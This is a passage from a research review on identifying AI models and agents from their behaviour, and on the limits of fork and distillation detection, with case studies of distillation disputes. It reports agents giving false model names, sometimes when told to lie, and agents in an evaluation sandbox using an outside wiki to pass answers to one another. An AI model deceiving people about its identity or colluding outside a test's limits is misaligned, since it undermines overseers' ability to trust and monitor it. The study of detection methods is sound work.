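In these records, changing the harness altered an agent's behaviour about as much as switching to a different generation of model. However, the harness comparison used only one model, Claude 3.5, in SWE-agent and Agentless. Agentless follows a largely fixed procedure that took an average of 13 steps whether or not the agent solved the problem, while SWE-agent lets the model decide the order of steps. Behaviour might differ less between two harnesses that both let the model decide.

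The distilled student, SWE-agent-LM-32B, started from Qwen's weights and was trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solving problems. The two were closer in behaviour than any other pair of agents in the study, yet Stemma's benchmark would count them as unrelated. Actions may therefore reveal distillation that a search for copied weights would miss. This evidence comes from only one pair, though, and both models ran in the same harness. The comparison also didn't include the original Qwen model, so it doesn't show how much of the resemblance came from the training.

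A classifier using ProcGrep's measurements assigned 85.7% of unseen records to the right agent, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Accuracy hardly changed when the test used only tasks absent from the training data, so the classifier had not just memorised what each agent did on a particular task. But three of the ten agents ran in harnesses that no other agent used, which made them easier to recognise. The models are also old, ranging from GPT-4 to Claude 4.

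### Traces left on websites

A website's operator can observe an agent without giving it a task. If the rival's claims agent looks up repair prices on a garage's website, the garage can record where it clicks, how far it scrolls and how long it waits between actions. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether such traces identify the model. They had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and choose products on Amazon, using a harness called Midscene.js. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks, divided into two sets for each site. A script recorded the actions, and a classifier used 41 measurements from each session.

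The study reports success as F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. Its headline figure, "up to 96%", is the score for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The average over all 14 models, called macro F1, ranged from 72.6% to 79.4% across the four sets of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. On the same Wikipedia questions, macro F1 fell from 97% with two candidate models to 78% with all 14.

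Lugoloobi and colleagues then ran six of the models in a second harness, Browser Use, which gives the model the text of the page as well as screenshots. Midscene.js provides only screenshots. With six candidates, random guessing would score 0.167.

| Task | Harness used for training | Macro F1 on Midscene.js | Macro F1 on Browser Use |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia questions | Midscene.js | 0.812 | 0.099 |
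| Wikipedia questions | Browser Use | 0.104 | 0.795 |
| Wikipedia questions | Both | 0.750 | 0.777 |
| Amazon shopping | Midscene.js | 0.827 | 0.164 |
| Amazon shopping | Browser Use | 0.214 | 0.807 |
| Amazon shopping | Both | 0.808 | 0.738 |

A classifier trained on only one harness was useless on the other, but training on both restored most of its accuracy. Classifiers also transferred poorly between websites. One trained on both Wikipedia sets reached only 29.7% on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon reached 26.0% on Wikipedia. An observer would therefore need labelled examples from every combination of model, harness and website.

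Most of the identifying information was in the timing, especially in how much an agent's pauses varied. Relying on timing is a weakness for finding stolen models, because a thief would probably run the copy on different hardware. In a test with three open models, switching the serving software left macro F1 at 0.83–0.84. Without any timing measurements, macro F1 was 0.70–0.73. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not vary processor type or server location.

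The test for unknown models left each of the 14 out of training in turn and measured how well the classifier separated its sessions from those of the other 13. The AUC was above 0.60 for most models and highest, at 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of Wikipedia questions. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to recognise on that set when it was included in training, but when it was left out, its AUC was only 0.38–0.47 on three of the four sets. On those three sets, the classifier usually scored Seed-2.0-Lite's sessions as more familiar than those of the models it had trained on, so Seed-2.0-Lite could be mistaken for one of them.

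Grouping models by family improved the results by at most about 3 percentage points. The gain should have been larger if the classifier had mostly confused models from the same family. The families in the study had only one or two members each, but the result suggests that browsing habits are only loosely related to lineage. If so, similar browsing would be weak evidence that one model descends from another.

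### Recognising the software instead of the model

A site that records network traffic as well as clicks can be more accurate, but it identifies something other than the model. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website with five small tests. In one, a button appears only when the cursor hovers over a panel, so an agent that reads the page's code may find the button without moving the mouse. Another delays a confirmation message by 1.5 to 3 seconds to see whether the agent waits for it.

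The site recorded each visitor's request timing, settings for opening an encrypted connection, web request headers, and behaviour on the page. A decision tree used this data to distinguish six agent systems, human visitors and traditional web crawlers with 100% accuracy. Its F1 score was above 60% after three requests.

The systems were AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and the computer-use agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The first three all ran on GPT-5.4-mini, so the differences between them must come from the software around the model. AutoGen, for example, gave inconsistent information about its browser. Claude and Gemini sent almost identical network traffic but used the mouse and keyboard differently.

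For the insurance company, such a match would mean only that the rival had built its agent with the same tools. A thief could also change most of these signals by moving a stolen model to another framework. Perfect accuracy on a fixed list of candidates and a single website is weak evidence of how well the method would work with unfamiliar agents on other websites.

### Agents that give a false name

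In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify both the model and the harness of agents that attack computer systems. The defender can't question such an agent and sees only what it does on the target, so the researchers used a decoy service that offers something valuable, such as passwords, but first requires information that helps to identify the visitor. They call it a shibboleth trap, after the biblical story in which people revealed their origin by how they pronounced a word.

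One trap asks visiting agents to name their model and then to write several documents, including an operator's log entry and a risk assessment. The defender first looks for a believable name, using a list of retired models and placeholders to help filter out common false answers. If none remains, a classifier compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. It counts sequences of two to five characters and picks the model with the most similar pattern.

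The experiments covered 15 models, seven kinds of attack and three general harnesses, plus Claude Code for Claude Opus 5. On the two traps that collected writing, the declared name alone identified the model correctly in 88–90% of runs. The writing alone did so in 36–54%, compared with about 7% for guessing, and combining the two raised accuracy to 90–92%.

An unfamiliar harness reduced accuracy much less here than in the browser study. When the classifier had no examples from the harness in use, its accuracy from writing alone fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. This is probably because a harness largely determines how and when an agent clicks, but usually passes on the agent's documents unchanged. What an agent writes during a task may therefore be the best evidence for comparing agents in different harnesses.

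The agents often declared false names even when nobody had told them to. About a third of the runs included at least one false name, and 13 of the 15 models at some point claimed to be the same retired version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rival agent's claim to be the owner's model is therefore not proof of copying.

In a separate experiment, Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name. The models did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of identifying them by their declared names fell from 95% to 8%. Their writing still identified the right model in 77% of the runs in which they had lied, compared with 81% of runs without the instruction.

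The 77% was measured under favourable conditions. The experiment used one trap and one kind of attack, and the classifier already had writing samples from every model, harness and task involved. This probably explains why the result is so much higher than the 36–54% in the main test. Pasquini and colleagues suggest trusting a declared name only if the defender has writing samples from that model. This rule raised overall accuracy under deception from 8% to 79%, but all three false names belonged to models without such samples. An operator could defeat the rule by falsely declaring a model that the defender does have samples from.

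The published tests also include no error rate for unknown models. The classifier always returns the most similar of the 15 models it knows, so it would misidentify any other model an attacker used. Adding a new model takes only a few writing samples and no retraining, but somebody has to know that the model exists.

A different trap identifies the harness. It shows the agent three passwords or access tokens in different formats. Some harnesses hide part of such secrets before passing them to the model, so the form in which the agent sends a secret back narrows down the harness. The trap also leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and it records whether several requests arrive together or one after another. This method identified the right harness in 92% of runs with four candidates. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so for that pair the test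 can't fully separate the effects of the harness from those of the model.

This could help with LIDAR's main limitation, that the tester must already know the harness. A monitor could identify the harness first and then choose the matching references. Nobody has tested this combination, and it would work only on agents that can be drawn to the monitor's server and given LIDAR's coding tasks.

### Comparing a population of agents

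A monitor could try to compare every pair of agents in a large population in two ways. It could compare their actions directly, but only if they share a harness. If 1,000 instances were evenly divided among four harnesses, only 124,500 of the 499,500 pairs would share one. It could instead identify the model behind each instance and look for matches. This needs only 1,000 identifications, but it also needs reference runs for each model in each harness. At LIDAR's rate of 90 task runs per combination, 24 models in four harnesses would take 8,640 runs.

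Matching names would also compound the errors, because the monitor has to name both instances correctly to recognise that they run the same model. At LIDAR's open-set rate of about 73%, and if errors are independent, it would name both correctly for only about 53% of the pairs that share a registered model. Two copies of an unregistered fork would ideally both be labelled "unknown", which doesn't link them to each other or to their parent.

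Even with perfect accuracy, these methods would identify only the model or the harness. They cannot tell a stolen copy from a paying customer's instance of the same model, because the actions of both follow the same patterns.

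## Why innocent pairs are flagged

The insurance company and its rival may both have bought their claims agents from the same supplier. The agents would then ask for documents in the same order and give the same wrong filing deadline, although neither firm copied the other. Unrelated models can also give similar answers, and agents can pick up habits from one another. Because forks are rare, nearly all pairs in a large population are innocent, and even a tiny false positive rate can produce far more false flags than true ones.

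### Authorised instances of one model

Buying an agent is already a normal alternative to building one. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe suppliers that sell agents as a service and often send engineers to adapt them to the customer. They also point out that when many instances start from one specification, the same flaw can appear in all of them. A shared mistake is some of the best evidence that two agents run the same model, but the agents of all of a supplier's customers may make the same mistake.

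According to the behavioural-twin argument, a detector that sees only behaviour can't distinguish a licensee's instance from a thief's. The argument comes from *Detecting Shadow AI*, which also tests it on a Windows computer with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads. Some of the workloads were twins, which ran the same script as one of the agents but connected to a service that isn't AI. Two rules based only on running processes and network connections flagged every twin. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the five runs.

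The experiment covered only two simple rules on one machine, so a detector that measured timing or traffic more finely might still separate agents from real automation. But it couldn't detect permission, which the paper describes as a property of identity and policy rather than behaviour.

### Many instances with few operators

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026, suggests that it can be ordinary for one operator to run dozens of near-identical agents, though an investigator might still find this suspicious. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, reports that the site's database, which the firm found open to anyone, listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. If every owner had exactly 88, about 65 million pairs of agents would have had the same owner, and a less even division would mean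 more such pairs.

We can infer little about a typical owner from the average, though. Wiz notes that Moltbook didn't limit registrations, so anyone could create millions of agents with a simple loop. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents (12% of those registered) posted or commented during its observation period.

The number of owners is uncertain too, because some people may have used several accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) counted 18,651 owner accounts on X (formerly Twitter). Of these, 31% had no followers, which suggests that people created some of them just for Moltbook. The paper also found that 31% of 22,020 early agents shared a base name with at least two others, and the largest such group had 167 members. Some operators clearly ran fleets of agents, but these counts don't show how common such fleets were among active agents.

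Agents with different owners could also behave alike because they followed the same instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how agents that joined Moltbook through the open-source framework OpenClaw fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carried it out. They would check the feed and perhaps comment or write a post. Moltbook redesigned the checklist in early March, and daily posts halved. Someone comparing activity logs would have seen thousands of agents change their habits at the same time, which might look like the work of one hidden operator. General advice such as "upvote good posts" did not change agents' behaviour in this way until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist.

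### Similar answers from unrelated models

Different models can give similar answers even without shared instructions. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They embedded the answers and measured the cosine similarity of each pair. Among 25 leading models, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3's answers had an average similarity of 0.81 with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with those of a Qwen model.

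Some answers even shared whole phrases. When asked to advertise a slim iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues don't know why this happens, but they suggest that developers may use overlapping data or train on other models' output. If the second explanation is right, some of these models may be related by distillation, and the resemblance would partly be evidence of undocumented lineage.

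Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will be closer than that, because they share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that pairs answering the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these did, so some convergence remained.

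Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had measured how similar people's answers are. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) have since done so in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, using 390 requests across 13 languages, with each request answered by at least three people. Pairs of the 23 open-weight models they tested gave more similar answers than pairs of people did in every language except Basque. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. The researchers checked that length didn't explain the similarity of answers from a single model, but they didn't report the same check for pairs of models.

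All three studies used the same embedding model, though with different requests and different language models.

| Pair of answers | Similarity | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
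| Same request, different models | 0.71–0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same request, same model | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

The reason answers are alike matters to the dispute over whether AI narrows human creativity, but similar answers can cause false flags in a fork detector whatever the reason. A detector would compare answers to the same question, and a similarity threshold of 0.8 would flag at least 20% of those pairs even when the ideas differ. If its designer had set the threshold using answers to unrelated questions, where only 0.05% of pairs exceed 0.8, the detector would flag at least 400 times as many pairs as expected. Averaging over many probes would reduce the error, but the baseline would still have to come from unrelated models that answer the same probes.

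More imaginative questions mostly add noise to comparisons between models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about …" on 15 models. The most effective was an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers differ, rose by 66% among answers from a single model but by only 26% among the models' average answers. The average dissimilarity between the models' averages did not increase at all.

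### Shared mistakes

Models often make the same mistake even when there are many ways to be wrong, so an identical mistake may not be better evidence of a fork than a similar style. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's HELM, and counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

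| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both err | Expected from random choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Suppose that a copy repeats its parent's mistakes 95% of the time. If unrelated models agreed on a third of their errors, ten independent shared mistakes would be about 35,000 times as likely between a copy and its parent as between unrelated models. If unrelated models agreed on 60%, the ratio would be only about 100. That ratio may be enough when an owner already has good reason to suspect a rival, but it is weak evidence in a search through millions of pairs. The wrong deadline in the insurance example is only one shared mistake, and both agents may have taken it from the same outdated web page.

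Accuracy can raise agreement between two models more than a shared developer does. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data, a shared developer adds 2 percentage points to expected agreement. If two models from different developers are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement is 13.5 points higher than that of two average models. On the Hugging Face data, shared developer and architecture matter more, but accuracy also raises agreement. Independent models may therefore resemble each other more as they improve. Stemma's filter drops questions on which a control model makes the same mistake, which removes some of this agreement, but it relies on a single control.

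On the HELM leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. Two Llama models with a documented link agreed less often, on 97% of shared errors. One of them is a vision model based on the language model behind the other. An undisclosed connection or a mistake in the leaderboard's data could explain the agreement between text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, but the answers alone can't show which is right.

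### Agents that copy one another

Agents that share a workspace can become more alike while they run. The best evidence comes from a small German wiki that AI agents began to edit in May and June 2026. OpenAI's evaluation system was testing these agents on timed questions about public statistics, and each agent ran for about an hour. The agents found they could edit the wiki from inside their sandboxes and used it to leave questions and answers for one another. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed 5,929 edits made under 1,201 usernames.

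The usernames alone could have misled a monitor. The agents were free to call themselves anything, but they built their names from only 256 pieces. The most common, "Open", appeared in 432 names. New agents tended to use a piece about as often as it appeared in the names they could see. If a fifth of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers put it in theirs. Names that had scrolled out of view had little influence, so the popular pieces changed from day to day.

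The same happened with wording. De Marzo and colleagues examined 17 choices between two forms, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of the test. If a share $\rho$ of the earlier uses on a page have form $A$, the probability that the next agent writes $A$ is approximately

$$P(A\mid\rho)=\mu_A+(1-\mu_A-\mu_B)\rho$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the probability that an agent writes $A$ when it sees only $B$, and $\mu_B$ is the probability of the reverse. Their sum, which measures how strongly agents keep to their own habits, averages 0.09 for terms invented on the wiki and 0.28 for typographic habits such as capital letters and commas in numbers.

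If an invented term has $\mu_A=\mu_B=0.045$, two agents that each see only form $A$ will choose the same form with a probability of $0.955^2+0.045^2$, or 91%. If one sees only $A$ and the other only $B$, the probability is 9%. Both pairs could run the same model, and the difference would come entirely from what the agents read. Most pages on the wiki were less uniform, so the real gap was smaller. Two uses on the same page were on average 19 percentage points more likely to match in form than two uses on different pages.

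Copying can therefore make unrelated agents look like forks if they read the same pages, or make a fork look unrelated to its parent if they read different ones. De Marzo and colleagues warn that whoever writes first can set the convention for later agents, so a dishonest owner could also plant an odd phrase where a rival's agent will read it and then present the phrase as evidence of theft.

All the agents on the wiki came from one developer's system, so the wiki doesn't show that agents built on unrelated models converge in this way. The server logs also don't record what each agent read, so De Marzo and colleagues inferred it from what was visible at the time. The pattern still suggests questioning an agent in a fresh session without access to shared pages, where its answers should mostly reflect the model's own habits. In passive logs, number formats and capitalisation would be safer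 evidence of a common model than an unusual term that agents could have picked up from one another.

### Base rates in a large population

Suppose a population of 10,000 instances contains 100 forked pairs. A detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent pairs, a much lower false positive rate than most text-based methods have demonstrated. Monitoring all pairs takes 49,995,000 comparisons. The next table contrasts this with checking 1,000 instances that investigators already have good reason to suspect, each against one reference. In that case, 100 of the suspects are forks.

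| | All pairs | Prior suspects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comparisons | 49,995,000 | 1,000 |
| Forked pairs | 100 | 100 |
| True flags | 90 | 90 |
| False flags | about 50,000 | about 1 |
| Precision | 0.18% | 99% |

The detector has the same recall and false positive rate in both columns. A flag multiplies the odds that a pair is a fork by the ratio of recall to the false positive rate, here $0.9/0.001=900$. Among the suspects, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 100 to 1. Among all pairs, they start at about 1 to 500,000 and rise only to about 1 to 556.

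*Detecting Shadow AI* estimates that a false positive takes a security analyst a few minutes. At five minutes each, 50,000 false flags would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Finding out whether a company has copied a competitor's agent would normally take far longer than five minutes.

For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could raise only 90 false ones, a false positive rate of about 1 in 555,000. For 95% to be correct, the rate would have to be about 1 in 10.5 million. Rates this low are also hard to demonstrate. If a tester checks $N$ independent innocent pairs and the detector flags none, the tester can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below about $3/N$. Establishing a rate below 1 in 555,000 would therefore take almost 1.7 million independent pairs, but Stemma's main benchmark has 672 unrelated pairs.

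The problem gets worse as the number of instances grows, because doubling the instances roughly quadruples the pairs. With 20,000 instances and 200 forked pairs, the same detector would produce 180 true flags and about 200,000 false ones, so precision would halve. Moltbook's 185,000 active agents form 17 billion pairs, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would give 17 million false flags.

An owner who wants to protect a single agent can compare it with the other 9,999 instances instead of comparing all pairs. This would give about ten false flags, few enough to investigate by hand. The table's results for checking prior suspects are probably better than an owner would get in practice, because suspects that already resemble the owner's agent are harder to clear than random ones. If the false positive rate among the 900 innocent suspects were 5%, 45 of them would be flagged and precision would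 be 67%.

These figures exclude authorised copies. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 instances run the same model under licence. They form 1,999,000 pairs, and a detector with 90% recall would flag about 1.8 million of them, 36 times as many as the false flags in the table. These flags would correctly identify shared lineage but would not help find theft. If a thief started one more copy of the model, it would add 2,000 pairs to the 1,999,000, and the monitor would need a register of authorised instances to tell them apart.

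### Correcting for millions of comparisons

Chance in the choice of probes or in the models' answers causes some false flags, and there are standard statistical corrections for this. A single test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis (here, that the two instances are no more alike than unrelated ones) up to 5% of the time. Davey and colleagues ran 299 such tests, one for each combination of model and language, so they could have expected about 15 significant results even if models were no more alike than people. After the Holm–Bonferroni correction, 271 of the 299 differences remained significant. Nikolić and colleagues apply the same correction to their controls.

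The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 49,995,000 pairs, a pair is flagged only if its p-value is below one in a billion. This raises the threshold for the z-score, the number of standard errors a result lies above the value expected by chance, from 1.6 to 6.0. The uncorrected test would almost always flag a fork with an expected z-score of 5, but the corrected test would flag it only 16% of the time.

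The tester can recover most of this loss by collecting more data. The expected z-score grows with the square root of the number of independent probes, so about twice as many probes would raise recall to 90%. Tests that shuffle answers are less practical at this scale because their smallest possible p-value is about one divided by the number of shuffles, so each pair would need a billion shuffles. A tester could instead estimate the extreme p-values from a fitted curve, but would then have to trust the curve far beyond the data.

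The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false flag, which is stricter than most monitors need. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flags that are false. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k\,q}{M}$$

and flags the first $k$ pairs. With $q=0.05$ and 90 flags, the threshold is about one in 11 million, or a z-score of 5.2. At that threshold, chance alone would produce about 4.5 false flags among the 49,995,000 pairs, which is 5% of the 90.

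No correction of this kind helps with innocent pairs that really are alike. Two claims agents from one supplier agree more often than unrelated agents, so the test correctly rejects the null hypothesis. The error is concluding that one of them is an unauthorised fork. More probes make this worse, as the falling precision in the tests by Nikolić and colleagues showed. A monitor can reduce false flags caused by chance with moderate effort, but it can reduce those caused by shared suppliers, training data or reading only if its controls share them too.

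### Pairs that share an instance

The corrections also have to account for dependence between pairs. Each of the 10,000 instances takes part in 9,999 comparisons, so every pair shares an instance with 19,996 other pairs. An agent that gives bland, average answers may resemble hundreds of others at once.

If every pair among 10,000 instances is compared, an average false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 50,000 false flags. These could be spread evenly, with each instance involved in about ten. Or five very generic instances could each match all the others, giving 49,985 flags, while the remaining pairs gave none. In the second case, an analyst could remove the false flags by excluding those five instances. But another sample of 10,000 might contain no such generic instances, or twice as many, so a rate measured on one population could be badly wrong for the next.

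The Bonferroni correction is valid no matter how the tests depend on one another. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is guaranteed only if the tests are independent or depend on one another in certain ways, and nobody has shown that comparisons between agents meet this condition. A more cautious version of the procedure works for any kind of dependence, but with 49,995,000 pairs it makes the threshold about 18 times stricter.

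Dependence also weakens the tests that measure a detector's error rate. Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 555,000 takes 1.7 million pairs, which about 1,830 control instances would provide. But at most 915 of those pairs can be chosen so that no two share an instance, and finding no false flags among 915 independent pairs would show only that the rate is below about 0.3%. The remaining pairs add some information, but much less than the same number of independent pairs would.

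Davey and colleagues had a similar problem, since 50 answers to one request form 1,225 pairs that are not independent. They averaged the pairs for each request and treated the request as the unit of analysis. Someone testing a fork detector could treat the instance as the unit, by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole instances and recalculating the error rate for each sample. A generic agent would enter or leave the sample with all its false matches, and the spread of the results would show how much the error rate depends on a few such agents. If many instances run the same model, drawing whole lineages would be safer.

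## What exposed copying in real disputes

Most public accusations that one AI company copied another's model have started from account records, source code or model files. Comparisons of the models' answers have usually come later, once there was a suspect. None of the disputes described here began with a search through every pair of models in a population.

### Distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and says the companies got access through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

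| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic cites for the link |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

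Metadata is the information that accompanies a request's text. Anthropic also used IP addresses and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. The prompts were suspicious only in bulk. Asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is an ordinary request on its own, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic describes some of its detectors as "behavioral fingerprinting", but they look for patterns in customers' requests. It doesn't mention comparing Claude with the finished Chinese models. Its search for accounts that act alike resembles population monitoring, but Anthropic has far better data than an outside observer would, because it receives every request and knows who paid for it.

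Account records show who collected answers, but not what the collector did with them. The MiniMax case comes closest to showing both. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, almost half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This shift is consistent with a company harvesting training data, although ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly.

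None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. Liu (2026) writes in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that OpenAI had made similar claims about DeepSeek earlier that month, and that DeepSeek had not commented on those either.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models and that the Chinese government probably knew. It advises developers to watch for heavy use relative to the subscription, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and traffic on the scale of a large business. Because the companies allegedly spread their requests across several services, the agencies also want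 model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to combine their records.

These are all signs of data collection. The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models that each company allegedly distilled, but don't explain how the agencies established this or cite any comparison of finished models. The dates for DeepSeek are also odd. The agencies say it gathered data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in early 2025, and the listed sources include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Some of the data may have gone into later versions of R1 and V3, but the entry doesn't mention any.

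China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless" and a pretext for an American monopoly, as The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports. Moonshot declined to comment. The state-run Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory gave no evidence. The agencies may have evidence they can't publish, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic has since made further allegations, saying it has disrupted campaigns by seven China-based labs and linking the largest to Alibaba, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

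### A model that called itself Claude

The model's own answers played a part in a dispute over Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026. Soon after the launch, people shared a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis that found a significant share of such answers, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

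A model's name for itself is weak evidence, however, since most models in the shibboleth-trap experiments also claimed to be Claude at some point. K3 could have picked up the name from Claude's answers on public web pages, or from data that Moonshot bought from somebody else. It would be more informative if K3 claimed to be Claude much more often than comparable models do, but that still wouldn't show how Moonshot got the data. The name is also easy to remove. The US agencies allege that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding agent into treating itself as a MiniMax product, and a developer who managed that could collect training data without Claude's name in it.

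Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. He cited US government information about an internal platform that switched between means of access, so his case again concerned data collection. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports his reply and AI experts' complaints about the lack of evidence.

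Two weeks is very little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so Xian's point is a good argument against the idea that K3 was mostly built from Fable's output. It doesn't rule out a short final round of training on Fable's answers or cover the older Claude models that the agencies also list. The Insider suggested that K3's weights, which Moonshot had promised to publish, might clarify the model's origin. They could reveal a link to another open model, but distillation doesn't copy weights, and Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private.

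### Whether distillation is unlawful

Proof of distillation wouldn't necessarily win a lawsuit. Aishwarya Tiwari, a graduate law student who reviewed US law for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, concludes that distillation "is not obviously illegal". She considers four kinds of claim:

- **Copyright:** A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. On her reading, a model's answers therefore have no protection.
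- **Trade secrets:** Answers that any customer can obtain are not secret. A court might still object to the scale of the copying, as one did in *Compulife v. Newman*, where the defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million quotes from a public insurance website. Each quote was public, but the court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret and that collecting so much of it with a bot could be improper.
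- **Contract:** The big developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. The terms bind only the customer who accepted them, and not somebody who buys the answers from that customer.
- **Computer fraud:** The federal anti-hacking law forbids unauthorised access. A paying customer with a valid account has authorisation, even if the purpose breaks the rules.

Tiwari's argument assumes a paying customer with a valid account. Anthropic alleges fraudulent accounts and access from a region it doesn't serve, which may strengthen a computer fraud claim, but the use of resellers makes a contract claim harder. The insurance company would have a stronger contract claim if its rival had opened an account in its own name and accepted terms that forbid training.

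Two bills in Congress would target large-scale distillation, but Tiwari notes that both were still in committee and would apply only to foreign adversaries or entities. They would not cover a domestic rival of the insurance company.

Critics also accuse the American developers of a double standard. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. The settlement weakens Anthropic's moral position more than its factual claims, because where Claude's training data came from has no bearing on who ran the 24,000 accounts.

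### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

The clearest behavioural evidence comes from a 2024 dispute over Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. A Hugging Face user called pzc163 noticed that Llama3-V's code and configuration matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, apart from formatting and variable names. The two models also had the same tokenizer, including special tokens that MiniCPM's developers had only just defined. The user made the accusation in a public thread, *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*.

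Llama3-V's developers said they had taken the tokenizer from an earlier MiniCPM model. The user replied that the earlier model's tokenizer was a different file, and that the model came out before Llama 3. According to the user, the developers also deleted the question from their project page.

MiniCPM's team then found that, after renaming the parameters, it could run Llama3-V's weights with MiniCPM's own code. MiniCPM could also read ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo slips, which it had learned from images that the team had scanned and labelled itself and never published. The team gave 1,000 such images to Llama3-V, MiniCPM and several other models built on Llama 3. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave identical answers on 87% of the images, while every other pair of models agreed on none.

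Llama3-V made 236 mistakes and MiniCPM made 194, and they were both wrong on 182 images. These totals imply the following split.

| | Llama3-V right | Llama3-V wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
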